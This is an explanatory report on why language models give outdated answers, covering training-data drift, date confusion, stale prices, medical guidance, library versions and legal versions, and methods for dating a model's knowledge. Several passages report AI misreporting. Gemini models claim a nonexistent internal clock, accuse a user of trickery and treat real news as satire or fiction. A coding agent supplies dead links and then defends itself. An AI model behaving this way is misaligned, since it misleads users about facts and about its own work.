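Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, had their lowest point in March 2020, as expected. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy, yet its lowest point was in mid-2019. Most of its data came from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. A crawl made in 2023 still contains Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from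 before 2023.

Developers try to remove repeated text, a step called deduplication, but two versions of an article that differ in a few sentences or footnote numbers often both survive. Several old versions can then outweigh the current one. The developers of the Falcon-RW model excluded every page on Wikipedia's own site from its training data, but the model still predicted Wikipedia text from around January 2020 best, because copies remained on other sites.

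Deduplication can also remove repetition that developers wanted. The Pile includes its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times to give it more weight. In tests, a model trained on a deduplicated Pile had an earlier effective cutoff because older copies from the web then had more relative weight.

Cheng and colleagues could confirm these causes only for models with public training data. Marone explains in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the team ran the same tests on some closed models but could not verify the findings.

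The Stanford study compares its tense test with this perplexity method and reports that the method's estimates differ from the end of the training data by 2.71 years on average. The comparison understates the method's accuracy, because the method is meant to date a model's knowledge of one source. For RedPajama, the training data ended in 2023, the implied year was 2021 and the perplexity method dated its knowledge of Wikipedia to 2019, which can all be correct because they measure different things.

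A model can also keep giving old answers even when it has learned newer ones. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and compared each model's answers with the correct ones for every year. Llama 2's answers fitted 2019 best, although its training data ran to September 2022.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 2022 answers to questions it could already sometimes get right, using prompts that mentioned no date. On new questions, the model's score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%. The fine-tuning examples didn't contain the answers to these new questions, so much of the gain probably came from knowledge the model already had but did not use by default.

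### Models that reject the date

In April 2025, a user of Gemini 2.5 was working on a script whose output included the current date. The model's written reasoning described the dates as "far in the future" and attributed this to the clock on the user's machine. The user replied that it was 3 April 2025. The model's reasoning then listed a typing error as the most likely explanation, and its reply gave the date as 3 April 2024, citing "my internal system clock and calendar data". The exchange appears in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum. Others in the thread pointed out that the model has no such clock.

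Gemini 3's training data ran through 2024, and it had no internet connection when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy first tried it, before its release in November 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accused Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year, and apologised after it gained access to current information.

Search results did not always correct a model's assumption about the year. The February blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model searched the web and correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning treated the results' 2026 dates and mentions of a second Trump term as signs of "alternate reality or satire". When asked about the most surprising events of 2026, the model considered in its reasoning whether the system clock was wrong or the user wanted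 predictions. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a reader who saw only those would not have noticed the confusion.

The model's doubts could also affect its work. The newsletter post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when its writer asked for help editing nonfiction about recent events, the model treated the text in its reasoning as "a purely fictional scenario". In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes a coding agent that offered to add references to a website and supplied links that were all dead. When the user asked about them, the agent's reply gave reasons for treating 2026 as the future.

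Every model's training data ends before people use the model, so the age of the data can't be the whole explanation. In 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind looked for the cause in fine-tuning. They measured what they call date confusion with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. Then they fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Ai2's Olmo 3 training set. The resulting model showed date confusion when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's own training set. The base model and the prompts were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the answers.

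The team then mixed the two sets of answers. Gemini's answers to the prompts that mentioned dates, a small share of the total, were enough to produce the confusion. Using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest prevented it. But when the team deleted those prompts instead, the confusion remained. The team suggests that the behaviour fits the general character of Gemini's other answers closely enough to appear without direct examples. Deleting bad examples would therefore probably not fix the problem, but replacing them with good ones might.

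Another suggestion, from readers of the February blog post, is that Google trained Gemini to distrust surprising text so that hidden instructions on web pages could not mislead it. That could be part of the cause, but it is speculation, whereas the DeepMind team changed the answers and saw the behaviour change.

Training can also make a model behave differently depending on whether it takes the date to be before or after a chosen year.

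### "2027 is not next year"

Some models had the right date and still made mistakes with it. On 7 January 2026, Firstpost's *‘2026 is next year’* (2026) reported that when a user asked whether next year was 2027, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, answered that next year was 2026. In May 2025, Android Authority (2025) had reported a similar error about the current year, and Google soon corrected it.

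About a week after the Firstpost report, *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (Landymore, 2026) compared several systems' answers to the question. AI Overviews answered that 2027 was "two years away from the current year (2026)" and that next year was 2028. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also first denied that 2027 was next year, but both corrected themselves within the same reply. Claude gave the date as 15 January 2026 immediately after its denial. Gemini 3, which had denied that the year was 2025 two months earlier, answered correctly.

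One explanation is that these models produced the "no" before working anything out. A model generates text in order, so an answer that starts with yes or no can't benefit from a calculation that comes later. The two self-corrections support this explanation. *Is 2026 next year?* (bryan, 2025), from a discussion of the same error about 2026 among users of the Kagi search engine, proposes that answers to yes-or-no questions begin with the reasoning.

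It doesn't explain why the first word was "no" rather than "yes", possibly because in text written up to the end of 2025, 2027 was always at least two years away. Google's phrase "two years away" would have been correct in 2025, so it may be an outdated relation between years that the model recalled. If so, models trained on data from 2026 should tend to make the same mistake about 2028 once 2027 begins, unless they work out the answer first.

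### Questions that name no year

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answers "Yes" when asked "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" and told to reply in one word. Most people would take the question to mean last December. The model gives the same answer for other months and for George Washington. It also answers that mammoths were still alive in December and that the social status of Black people in Alabama in June was "Enslaved". GPT-4o, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude and Gemini have made similar mistakes.

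The error is in the as-of date. The model appears to answer for the period it associates with the subject instead of for the present. Temporal drift can't explain this, because Obama left office in January 2017, years before these models' training data ended.

A small experiment supports this. When asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of about 100%, compared with 20% for 12 December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the date alone may be enough to suggest the Second World War. GPT-5 gave about 50% for both days, so the effect varies between models.

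The models may also be treating the wording as a puzzle. When Gemini reasoned about the mammoths, it took the question to be whether the species had ever lived through a December, and never considered the most recent December. Each explanation may be right for different questions, but the evidence so far consists of a few informal tests. When GPT-4.1 answers the Alabama question in a full sentence, it usually makes clear that it is describing an earlier period, which a one-word answer does not do.

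## Outdated office-holders, prices, medical guidance and software versions

How a fact changes affects how wrong an outdated answer is and how easily a user can spot it. An office passes to a new holder on a single day, while most prices rise gradually, month by month. Medical organisations revise their advice every few years. Developers of software libraries, which are ready-made code for other programmers, release numbered versions and usually leave the old ones online.

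### Office-holders

If people write about an office at a steady rate, a leader who held it for eight years appears in sixteen times as much text as a successor who took over six months before the training data ends. A burst of news about the successor narrows the gap, but the model may still learn both names and answer with the old one.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested whether models favor former office-holders over their successors, using 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach between 2010 and 2024. They asked four small open models who held each position, without giving a date, and compared the probabilities of the old and new names. Each model gave the old name a higher probability in 53% to 54% of cases.

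Some of those models may never have learned the newer name. To check, the researchers repeated each question with a date from the new holder's tenure ("As of 2024, who was..."). They kept cases where the new name then had an average log probability of at least −3 per token, or a probability of about 5%. Between 28% and 66% of cases passed. In 4% to 10% of these, the old name ranked above the new one without the date but below it with the date. The share was highest for heads of state, at 7% to 24%.

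These conflicts make up only about 2% to 13% of the cases in which the old name came first. In many of the others, the model probably hadn't learned the newer name well enough to produce it, so rewording the question wouldn't help.

Where a conflict did exist, the best remedy was to put "In [date]:" before the question, which moved the newer name into first place in 61% to 81% of these cases. An instruction to give "the current, most up-to-date fact" did so in only 15% to 42%, perhaps because it doesn't specify which date counts as current.

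These percentages don't estimate how often users get an outdated name, because every question was about a position that had changed hands, and the models had at most 8 billion weights and no post-training. But fine-tuning doesn't remove the lag completely. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to answer for a chosen year, it did better for 2021 than for 2022, the year its training data ended.

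### Prices and wages

A web page that quotes a price often stays online after the price has gone up, so a model's training data contains many years of prices for the same thing. An outdated price is harder to recognise than an outdated name, because prices vary between shops and towns and an estimate a few percent too low looks reasonable.

Suppose a model drafts a $100,000 budget for refitting an office, using prices that are two years old. If inflation has been 3% a year, the same work now costs

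$100,000 × 1.03² = $106,090,

so the budget falls about 6% short. In general, with inflation i and prices t years old, the extra cost as a share of the budget is (1 + i)^t − 1. At 3%, it reaches almost 16% after five years.

The errors also add up when prices are totaled, because inflation makes nearly all the old prices too low. If the errors were random, some prices would be too high and others too low, and the errors would partly cancel out.

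Some prices jump instead. Suppose $10,000 of the budget was for computer memory, and memory has doubled in price while everything else rose by 3% a year. The memory now costs $20,000 and the rest $95,481, for a total of $115,481, so the budget is more than 15% short. Someone who knew that the prices were two years old could add 6% to every line, which would fix the first budget but leave this one about $9,400 short. If a medicine's price had dropped because cheaper copies came on the market, adding 6% would make the estimate worse.

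The UK's main minimum wage rose from £11.44 to £12.21 an hour on 1 April 2025. An employer who used the old rate to budget that month's pay for minimum-wage staff would have needed 6.7% more than planned.

### Medical guidance

Medical advice changes as organisations reassess it in light of new evidence. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which assess the research on a medical question, and later updates many of them. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) turned the summaries of Cochrane's reviews from 2000 to 2024 into a dataset of 16,501 questions called MedRevQA. The verdict on each question is supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once and changed its verdict on 512, which form a second dataset, MedChangeQA.

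One of them is whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease, in very premature babies. A 2014 review strongly supported their use. The 2023 update called for more large, high-quality trials, and the dataset labels its verdict "not enough information". Mistral 24B answered that the evidence supported probiotics and cited the 2014 review.

The eight models in the study gave the old verdict for 32% to 41% of the 512 questions. This is weak evidence of outdated knowledge, because guessing among three verdicts would give the old one about a third of the time. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the latest ones, but by less than five points on the study's 100-point accuracy measure.

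The study has stronger evidence about why old findings persist. The researchers counted how often each review's title appeared in OLMo 2's training data, and older reviews' titles generally appeared more often. Five models' average score was also lower on questions from each year after 2016 than on questions from any earlier year. Their training data ran into 2023, so the cutoff can't explain the drop.

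Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence, because they can include the outdated advice as an option. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about differences between successive guidelines from the same organisation. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible but wrong alternatives and "I don't know". The table shows how often four of the models chose each option.

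| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Either wrong alternative | Don't know or invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 chose the outdated advice about five times as often as the other two wrong options combined, so most of its wrong choices came from recalling old guidance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same ratio was less than two to one. GPT-4o gave the fewest outdated answers, but mainly because it often declined to answer.

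Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. That fits the explanation that newer advice has had less time to spread through the training data.

The models don't always give outdated advice, however. They learned much of the advice but didn't reliably learn when it applied. When the researchers asked what an earlier guideline had recommended and gave its year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current advice. In another test, the researchers asked whether a recommendation applied in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5's answers changed at the right point for only 3.6% of the guideline changes and followed no consistent pattern for 78%.

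### Software functions and versions

When developers replace a function in a library, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, which warns programmers to stop using it, and remove it in a later version. Code that uses the old function remains online, so training data mixes old and new usage, as *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) explains, and models may continue to suggest the old function. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on eight Python libraries, in which models used deprecated functions at rates of 25% to 38%.

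A program that calls a removed function stops with an error. If the function is only deprecated, the program usually still works, perhaps with a warning. When developers abandon a whole package, it gets no more bug fixes. According to *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025), abandoned packages often remain available, so programs that use them may have hidden security flaws.

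Models also choose old versions of libraries that developers still maintain. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and told them to write a version number next to each library in the code. Depending on the model, the median version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff. Both ends of that range are uncertain because the researchers had to ask the two models at those ends for their own cutoffs. For GPT-5.4, whose developer publishes a cutoff, the lag was about 16 months.

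The models often gave the same version number. For the requests library, which programs use to fetch web pages, 75% of the version numbers were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 published versions.

In 37% to 56% of the tasks, at least one library version had a publicly known security vulnerability. For example, version 41.0.3 of the cryptography library installs without an error but has seven known vulnerabilities. Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the vulnerabilities had become public before the model's cutoff.

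Old versions explain only part of that result. The researchers used only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and when a model gave no version, they counted the newest release, which could be vulnerable too. When they asked GPT-5.4 to list the libraries in a separate file, it gave versions for only 6% of them, so they counted the newest release for nearly all the rest. Even so, 28% of the tasks included a vulnerable version, compared with 46% when GPT-5.4 wrote the versions in the code. This rough comparison suggests that its choice of versions accounts for about 18 of the 46 percentage points.

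The rates in real projects are much lower. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests (proposed code changes) from 2,807 popular GitHub projects. When coding agents added or updated a library, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83% of the people's.

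The agents and people may have worked on different tasks, so the difference between 2.46% and 1.64% doesn't show that agents are more careless. But the agents' choices were harder to fix. In 37% of their cases, compared with 13% for people, the nearest patched release was a new major version, which may require changes to the rest of the code.

Coding agents also have few occasions to choose a version for a new library. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) found that agents added a new library in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests. The agents specified a version for 75% of these additions.

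### Does web search solve the problem?

Many assistants can now search the web. For a direct question, such as who the pope is, outdated training data often no longer matters much, because one good source will answer it.

Medical advice is harder to look up, because the assistant has to find the right guideline and apply all of it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested the second step on 1,709 guideline changes, giving 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but included every part of the change in only 77.9%.

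Qwen3-4B, the small model that the researchers studied most closely, failed to apply the whole change in 42% of cases but kept outdated content in only 6%. More often it left out a detail, such as which patients the advice applied to, or got the strength of the recommendation wrong. Two clinicians checked 300 of its answers and judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those also clinically incorrect. An instruction to give the new evidence priority reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% but had no clear effect on completeness.

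Giving a model current evidence therefore removes most of its outdated advice, but models are less reliable at finding that evidence themselves. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 tools for searching the medical literature, accuracy on current advice changed by between −3.2 and +5.6 percentage points. In one failure, one of the models had found the right guideline but also other documents that may have contradicted it.

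Models have similar difficulties with programming. Ashik and colleagues gave 11 older models short descriptions of recent changes to Python libraries. The models adopted the change in about 75% of cases, but only 43% of the resulting code ran. With the full documentation, 66% did. In one case from *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a set of programming problems that depend on library versions, a coding assistant with web search still failed to find the right function for a calculation.

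In all these tests, the user or researcher had already pointed the model to the fact that might have changed. Many requests depend on such a fact without drawing attention to it. If a user asks for a budget for rewiring a house, the model needs a current copper price, but it can fill in a figure from its training data without treating the price as a separate question. The same can happen with the version number in a line of code, or with a prime minister's name in a speech that a user wants translated and updated.

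An error message can prompt an agent to look for a newer version of a package. For example, some older packages need a module called distutils to install, and Python 3.12 removed it, so an agent that chooses one of them gets an error. Version 41.0.3 of the cryptography library is also outdated but causes no error, and a program that uses it may pass all its tests. Agents that run their own code are therefore likely to correct only the outdated choices that stop it working.

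Programmers can find many of the remaining vulnerable versions with software that checks a project's libraries against a public list of vulnerabilities. A budget has no such automatic check unless someone sets one up, and its total will add up correctly even if every price in it is two years old.

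## Outdated law and the opposite error

The newest information is usually right for a budget or a list of office-holders, but courts generally judge an event by the rules in force when it happened. A model can therefore go wrong by applying a rule that had already expired by then or one that had not yet taken effect.

### The date that decides the case

In Germany, a tenant who would suffer hardship by moving out can object to the landlord's notice of termination. Section 574b of the Civil Code used to require a written objection, which meant a handwritten signature. The Bundestag's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), an act to reduce bureaucracy, replaced "schriftlich" (in writing) with "in Textform" (in text form). Text form requires only a legible message that names the sender and is given on a durable medium, so an email is enough. The change took effect on 1 January 2025, according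 to the legal publisher Haufe.

Suppose a tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025 and objects by email on 20 February. The objection is valid, but the same email would have been invalid in December 2024. The as-of date is the day of the objection, not the day someone asks a model about the case. If e is the date of the event, the right answer is a(q, e), and later changes in the law don't affect it.

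In another case, the older rule governs. On 3 March 2017, a German police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample without consulting an available judge. The order was unlawful because section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure then reserved that decision for a judge unless waiting would endanger the evidence. An amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017 lets the police order such samples themselves for certain traffic offences. A model that applies the current text would wrongly conclude that the order was lawful.

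Both cases are test questions from a study at the Technical University of Munich by Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), *Asking For An Old Friend*. It distinguishes two errors. Let c be the end of the training data and m the date on which an amendment takes effect. Post-cutoff staleness means applying the old rule when

c < m ≤ e,

as in the tenant's case for a model whose data ended in October 2024. Recency bias means applying the new rule when

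e < m,

as in the blood-sample case. A model can make the second error even if it has learned both versions.

### Retrieval restricted by date

To measure the two errors, the Munich researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write 697 questions based on successive versions of six German statutes. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed them and accepted 312:

- 115 questions depend on an amendment that took effect after the tested models' training data ended.
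- 113 depend on an earlier version of a single provision.
- 84 require several provisions, at least one of them in an earlier version.

One question in the last group concerns an auditor who negligently approved false accounts in March 2020, causing the company a loss of €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The current cap for such a company is €1.5 million, so a model using today's law would award the full loss.

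The researchers tested each model without help, with web search, and with two kinds of retrieval from a database of dated statutes. In both kinds, a program first found the date in the question and excluded every version of the law not in force on that date. One method then selected the passages most similar to the question, while the other let the model choose sections from the statute's table of contents. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

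The table shows how often each model reached a fully correct conclusion.

| Questions and model | No help | Web search | Dated retrieval by similarity | Dated retrieval by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amended after cutoff** | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| **Earlier version, one provision** | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
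| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| **Earlier version, several provisions** | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

The scores without help are worse than they look, because many questions have only two possible conclusions, such as lawful or unlawful, and guessing would often succeed. On the questions about later amendments, neither model gave any answer with fully correct reasoning. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

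Web search helped the Claude models much more than the ChatGPT models. On the later amendments, it raised the share of answers that applied the right version from 5% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but only from 14% to 17% for ChatGPT-5.1. On questions that required an earlier version of the law, average scores with web search were 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (on a 0-to-1 scale) for events after October 2014 than for older ones. The other settings showed no significant difference. Prior and colleagues attribute the gap to search engines that favour current pages and so return the current statute.

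Dated retrieval gave the best results for every model, whichever method selected the passages. When the researchers removed the date filter for a subset of questions, accuracy dropped substantially. Even with dated retrieval, though, no model's reasoning was fully correct in more than 53% of its answers in any category.

These results come from artificial questions, and the reviewers rejected more than half of those that Gemini wrote. They accepted the blood-sample question although it wrongly gives 3 March 2017 as a Tuesday instead of a Friday, an error that doesn't affect the answer. More importantly, each question states the decisive date plainly enough for a simple text search to find it, which a client's account of a dispute may not do. The researchers also chose only questions whose answer depends on the version of the law, so the scores don't show how often models get ordinary legal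 questions wrong.

### Newer law applied to older cases

The Munich researchers call their evidence for recency bias mixed, since the only significant effect appeared with web search. A larger test based on real Chinese cases found that the models themselves strongly preferred newer law. China's Civil Code replaced separate laws on contracts, property, inheritance and other subjects on 1 January 2021, but a court that decides a dispute in 2023 may still have to apply the earlier law, for example to a guarantee given in 2016.

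Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts had applied the Code in half of them and the earlier laws in the other half. The researchers gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases, without the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. They scored each answer as

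score = provisions named in the right version / all provisions named by the model or the court.

A model that lists the right provisions and an equal number of irrelevant ones therefore scores 0.5. All nine models in the main test scored above 0.70 on cases under the Code and below 0.25 on cases under the earlier laws. The researchers later tested newer models, including the last two in this table. All five models used their highest reasoning setting.

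| Model | Cases under earlier law | Cases under the Civil Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.014 | 0.820 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.135 | 0.843 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.237 | 0.701 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.323 | 0.717 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.329 | 0.743 |

In the main test, 69% to 94% of errors, depending on the model, came from citing the Code where an earlier law governed. The opposite mistake accounted for at most 14%.

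The models had some knowledge of the earlier laws. When the researchers showed them a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or its predecessor, they answered 88% to 100% of 50 questions correctly. They also correctly answered more than 80% of 16 questions about which law applies under a stated condition, such as a contract signed before 2021 and performed afterwards. However, both tests offered only two options, and their wording made it clear that the task was to choose between old and new law.

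Adding a reminder to the prompt had a similar effect. The reminder was to pay attention to the timing of events and to whether the law applies retroactively, and it included no rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases rose from 0.135 to 0.474 and GPT-5.4's from 0.237 to 0.416. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.113, and 0.156 when the prompt also summarised the rules.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't use it by default. The reminder may also have made models favour older law in general. The researchers tested it only on cases under the earlier laws, so a model that applied old law to every case would have improved too. The newer models' results give some reason for concern. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to a medium amount, its score on older cases rose from 0.124 to 0.410, but its score on cases under the Code fell from 0.788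 to 0.682.

Models may know the versions of the Civil Code better than those of other laws, because it was a famous reform and most amendments get far less attention. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of Chinese statutes more broadly by giving models the name of a law and a date and asking which version was in force. The best of eight models answered 61% of 452 questions correctly. On average, in 85% of the errors, the model named the right law but gave the wrong version or left the version out. Models did much better when the question named a version and asked whether it was in force on a given date. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 3 Flash got 93% of those right. A model may therefore recognise the right version when the question names it but fail to produce it otherwise.

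A preference for newer law seems to contradict the finding that models lag behind on medical guidelines. The difference may be how long the new rule had existed. The Civil Code had been in force for years when the newer models' training data ended, so they had probably seen a lot of writing about it. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. When asked to recite provisions from 13 versions of Chinese criminal and procedural law, dating from 2000 to 2025, models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, close to their training cutoffs, and worse on both earlier and later ones. A model that favours the version it remembers best will apply outdated law to recent events and newer law to events that predate it.

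Older law in common-law countries, where courts can overrule earlier decisions, is also harder for models. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models were more accurate on overruling decisions from 1954 to 2025 than on earlier ones. That suggests weaker knowledge of old cases, but it doesn't show that the models would choose a newer rule over an older one.

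### Event dates, versions and transitional provisions

To answer a legal question reliably, a system first needs the date of the event that decides the answer. Search agents often leave this date out of their queries. Fan and colleagues compared several agents, all built on the same small model, on two sets of legal questions. The existing agents wrote between 97 and 227 queries that mentioned a time. The researchers' own agent, trained on dated questions, wrote 502 on one set and 537 on the other.

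That agent could also search all historical versions of 16 Chinese statutes, each marked with the period when it was valid. In an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, its date filter retrieved the old Inheritance Law, under which a recorded will could not override a notarised one. The other systems applied the Civil Code and reached the opposite conclusion. When asked to recite provisions, the agent scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the official text, compared with 63.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2, the best model working from memory. On questions from people seeking legal advice, however, the agent scored 35.2, below the 43.0 of DeepSeek-V3.2, which is a much larger model.

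A date filter also needs a complete collection of past versions of the law, which may not exist in official form. Germany has no authoritative, machine-readable public database of them, so the Munich researchers used buzer.de, a private website. Building the versions automatically from amending acts is risky. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites earlier research in which models reproduced the amended text exactly in 50% of cases with one amendment and 21% with a chain of them. Gaps in a record of amendments can also cause errors in automated graders that check whether a cited document is still in force.

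A system that has the right date and every version of a law can still choose the wrong version if it ignores the transitional provisions, which specify how a new rule applies to existing situations. The act that changed the tenant's objection also cut how long businesses must keep invoices from ten years to eight. The shorter period applied to every invoice whose ten years had not yet run out, with a later start for banks and insurers. The new rule therefore governs a shop's invoice from 2018, but a filter set to 2018 would retrieve the old one.

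The same act treated commercial leases differently. For leases of more than a year, it relaxed the required form from written form to text form. A lease that does not meet this requirement counts as open-ended. The old rule continued to apply to existing leases until 1 January 2026, unless the parties agreed a change to the lease after the act took effect. Since 2 January 2026, the new rule has applied in full to old leases as well (Arnold, *Die Einführung des Textformerfordernisses in der Gewerberaummiete*, 2024).

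Suppose the parties agreed a ten-year lease by email in 2023 and never changed it. A system asked in June 2025 whether the lease met the form requirement should have applied the old rule, even though the new one was already in force. In February 2026, it should apply the new rule to the same lease. The provision that determines which rule applies is in a separate statute, the Introductory Act to the Civil Code, so a search limited to the Civil Code would miss it.

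## Telling an expired answer from a correct one

Checking every answer against a current source takes time and money, so it would help to know which answers have probably expired. Their wording gives little indication of this. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) describes asking Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and expressed no doubt that they were current. The European Union had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024, after the model's stated cutoff.

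### Why confidence doesn't reveal expiry

A common way to find doubtful answers is to measure how sure the model is. If it gives the possible next words the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Entropy is zero when a model gives one word all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more words. It can help detect a guess, because a model that never learned a name tends to spread its probability over many names. But the model learned an expired answer as a fact, often from thousands of pages, so entropy can be as low for an expired answer as for a correct one.

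Elbadry and colleagues measured the entropy of six small open models' answers to questions about who held a post or owned a company. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated answers and 2.93 for confabulations. Higher entropy means lower confidence, so the models were less confident in outdated answers than in correct ones on average. However, 31% of outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. A filter that flagged answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the outdated ones.

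Asking the same question several times doesn't help much either. Semantic entropy measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, so an outdated answer scores as reliable if the model names the same former office-holder every time.

Other methods try to find the date when a model's knowledge ends. Users who know that date can expect that the model may lack information about later events, but they can't tell from the date alone whether a particular answer has expired, because much of what the model learned before then is still true.

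### Dating a model from the news

Pęzik and colleagues date a model's knowledge by asking it about a long series of news events. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a DeepSeek model to draft about 8,400 questions, and kept the 1,713 whose answers would have been hard to predict. For example, they accepted a question about the date of an actor's death but rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because the holiday falls on the same date every year.

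This gives about seven questions a week. The prompt includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" instead of speculating. The DeepSeek model then scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matches the correct one. Its scores agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions.

With the scores in order of event date, an algorithm called PELT looks for sudden drops. In its usual form for changes in an average, it divides the series into segments so as to minimise

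sum of (score − segment average)² + β × number of breaks.

The penalty β stops the algorithm from adding a break at every random fluctuation. Suppose a model scores 2 on ten questions and then 0 on the next ten. Without a break, the average is 1 and the squared differences from it add up to 20. A break in the middle reduces the sum to zero, so the algorithm adds it if β is below 20.

The table compares the breaks with the cutoffs that developers and the models themselves gave.

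| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Breaks in news knowledge | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | July 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
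| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | March 2023 | December 2023 |

The stated cutoff was close to the last break for the first three models, but seven to ten months after it for the others. A model's knowledge can also decline gradually across several months of events. The online leaderboard from Pęzik and colleagues' project gives August 2025 as the stated cutoff of Claude Opus 4.5. The model's average score was 1.50 for events in December 2024, 0.62 for February 2025 and zero for June.

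Errors are also possible in the other direction, because a model may know about events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that this knowledge can extend up to a few months past the cutoff. Developers publish the date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and it doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing newer.

A refusal scores zero, so a break can also mark the date from which developers trained the model to decline. After its last break, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of questions. GPT-OSS-120B refused only 32% and mostly got the rest wrong.

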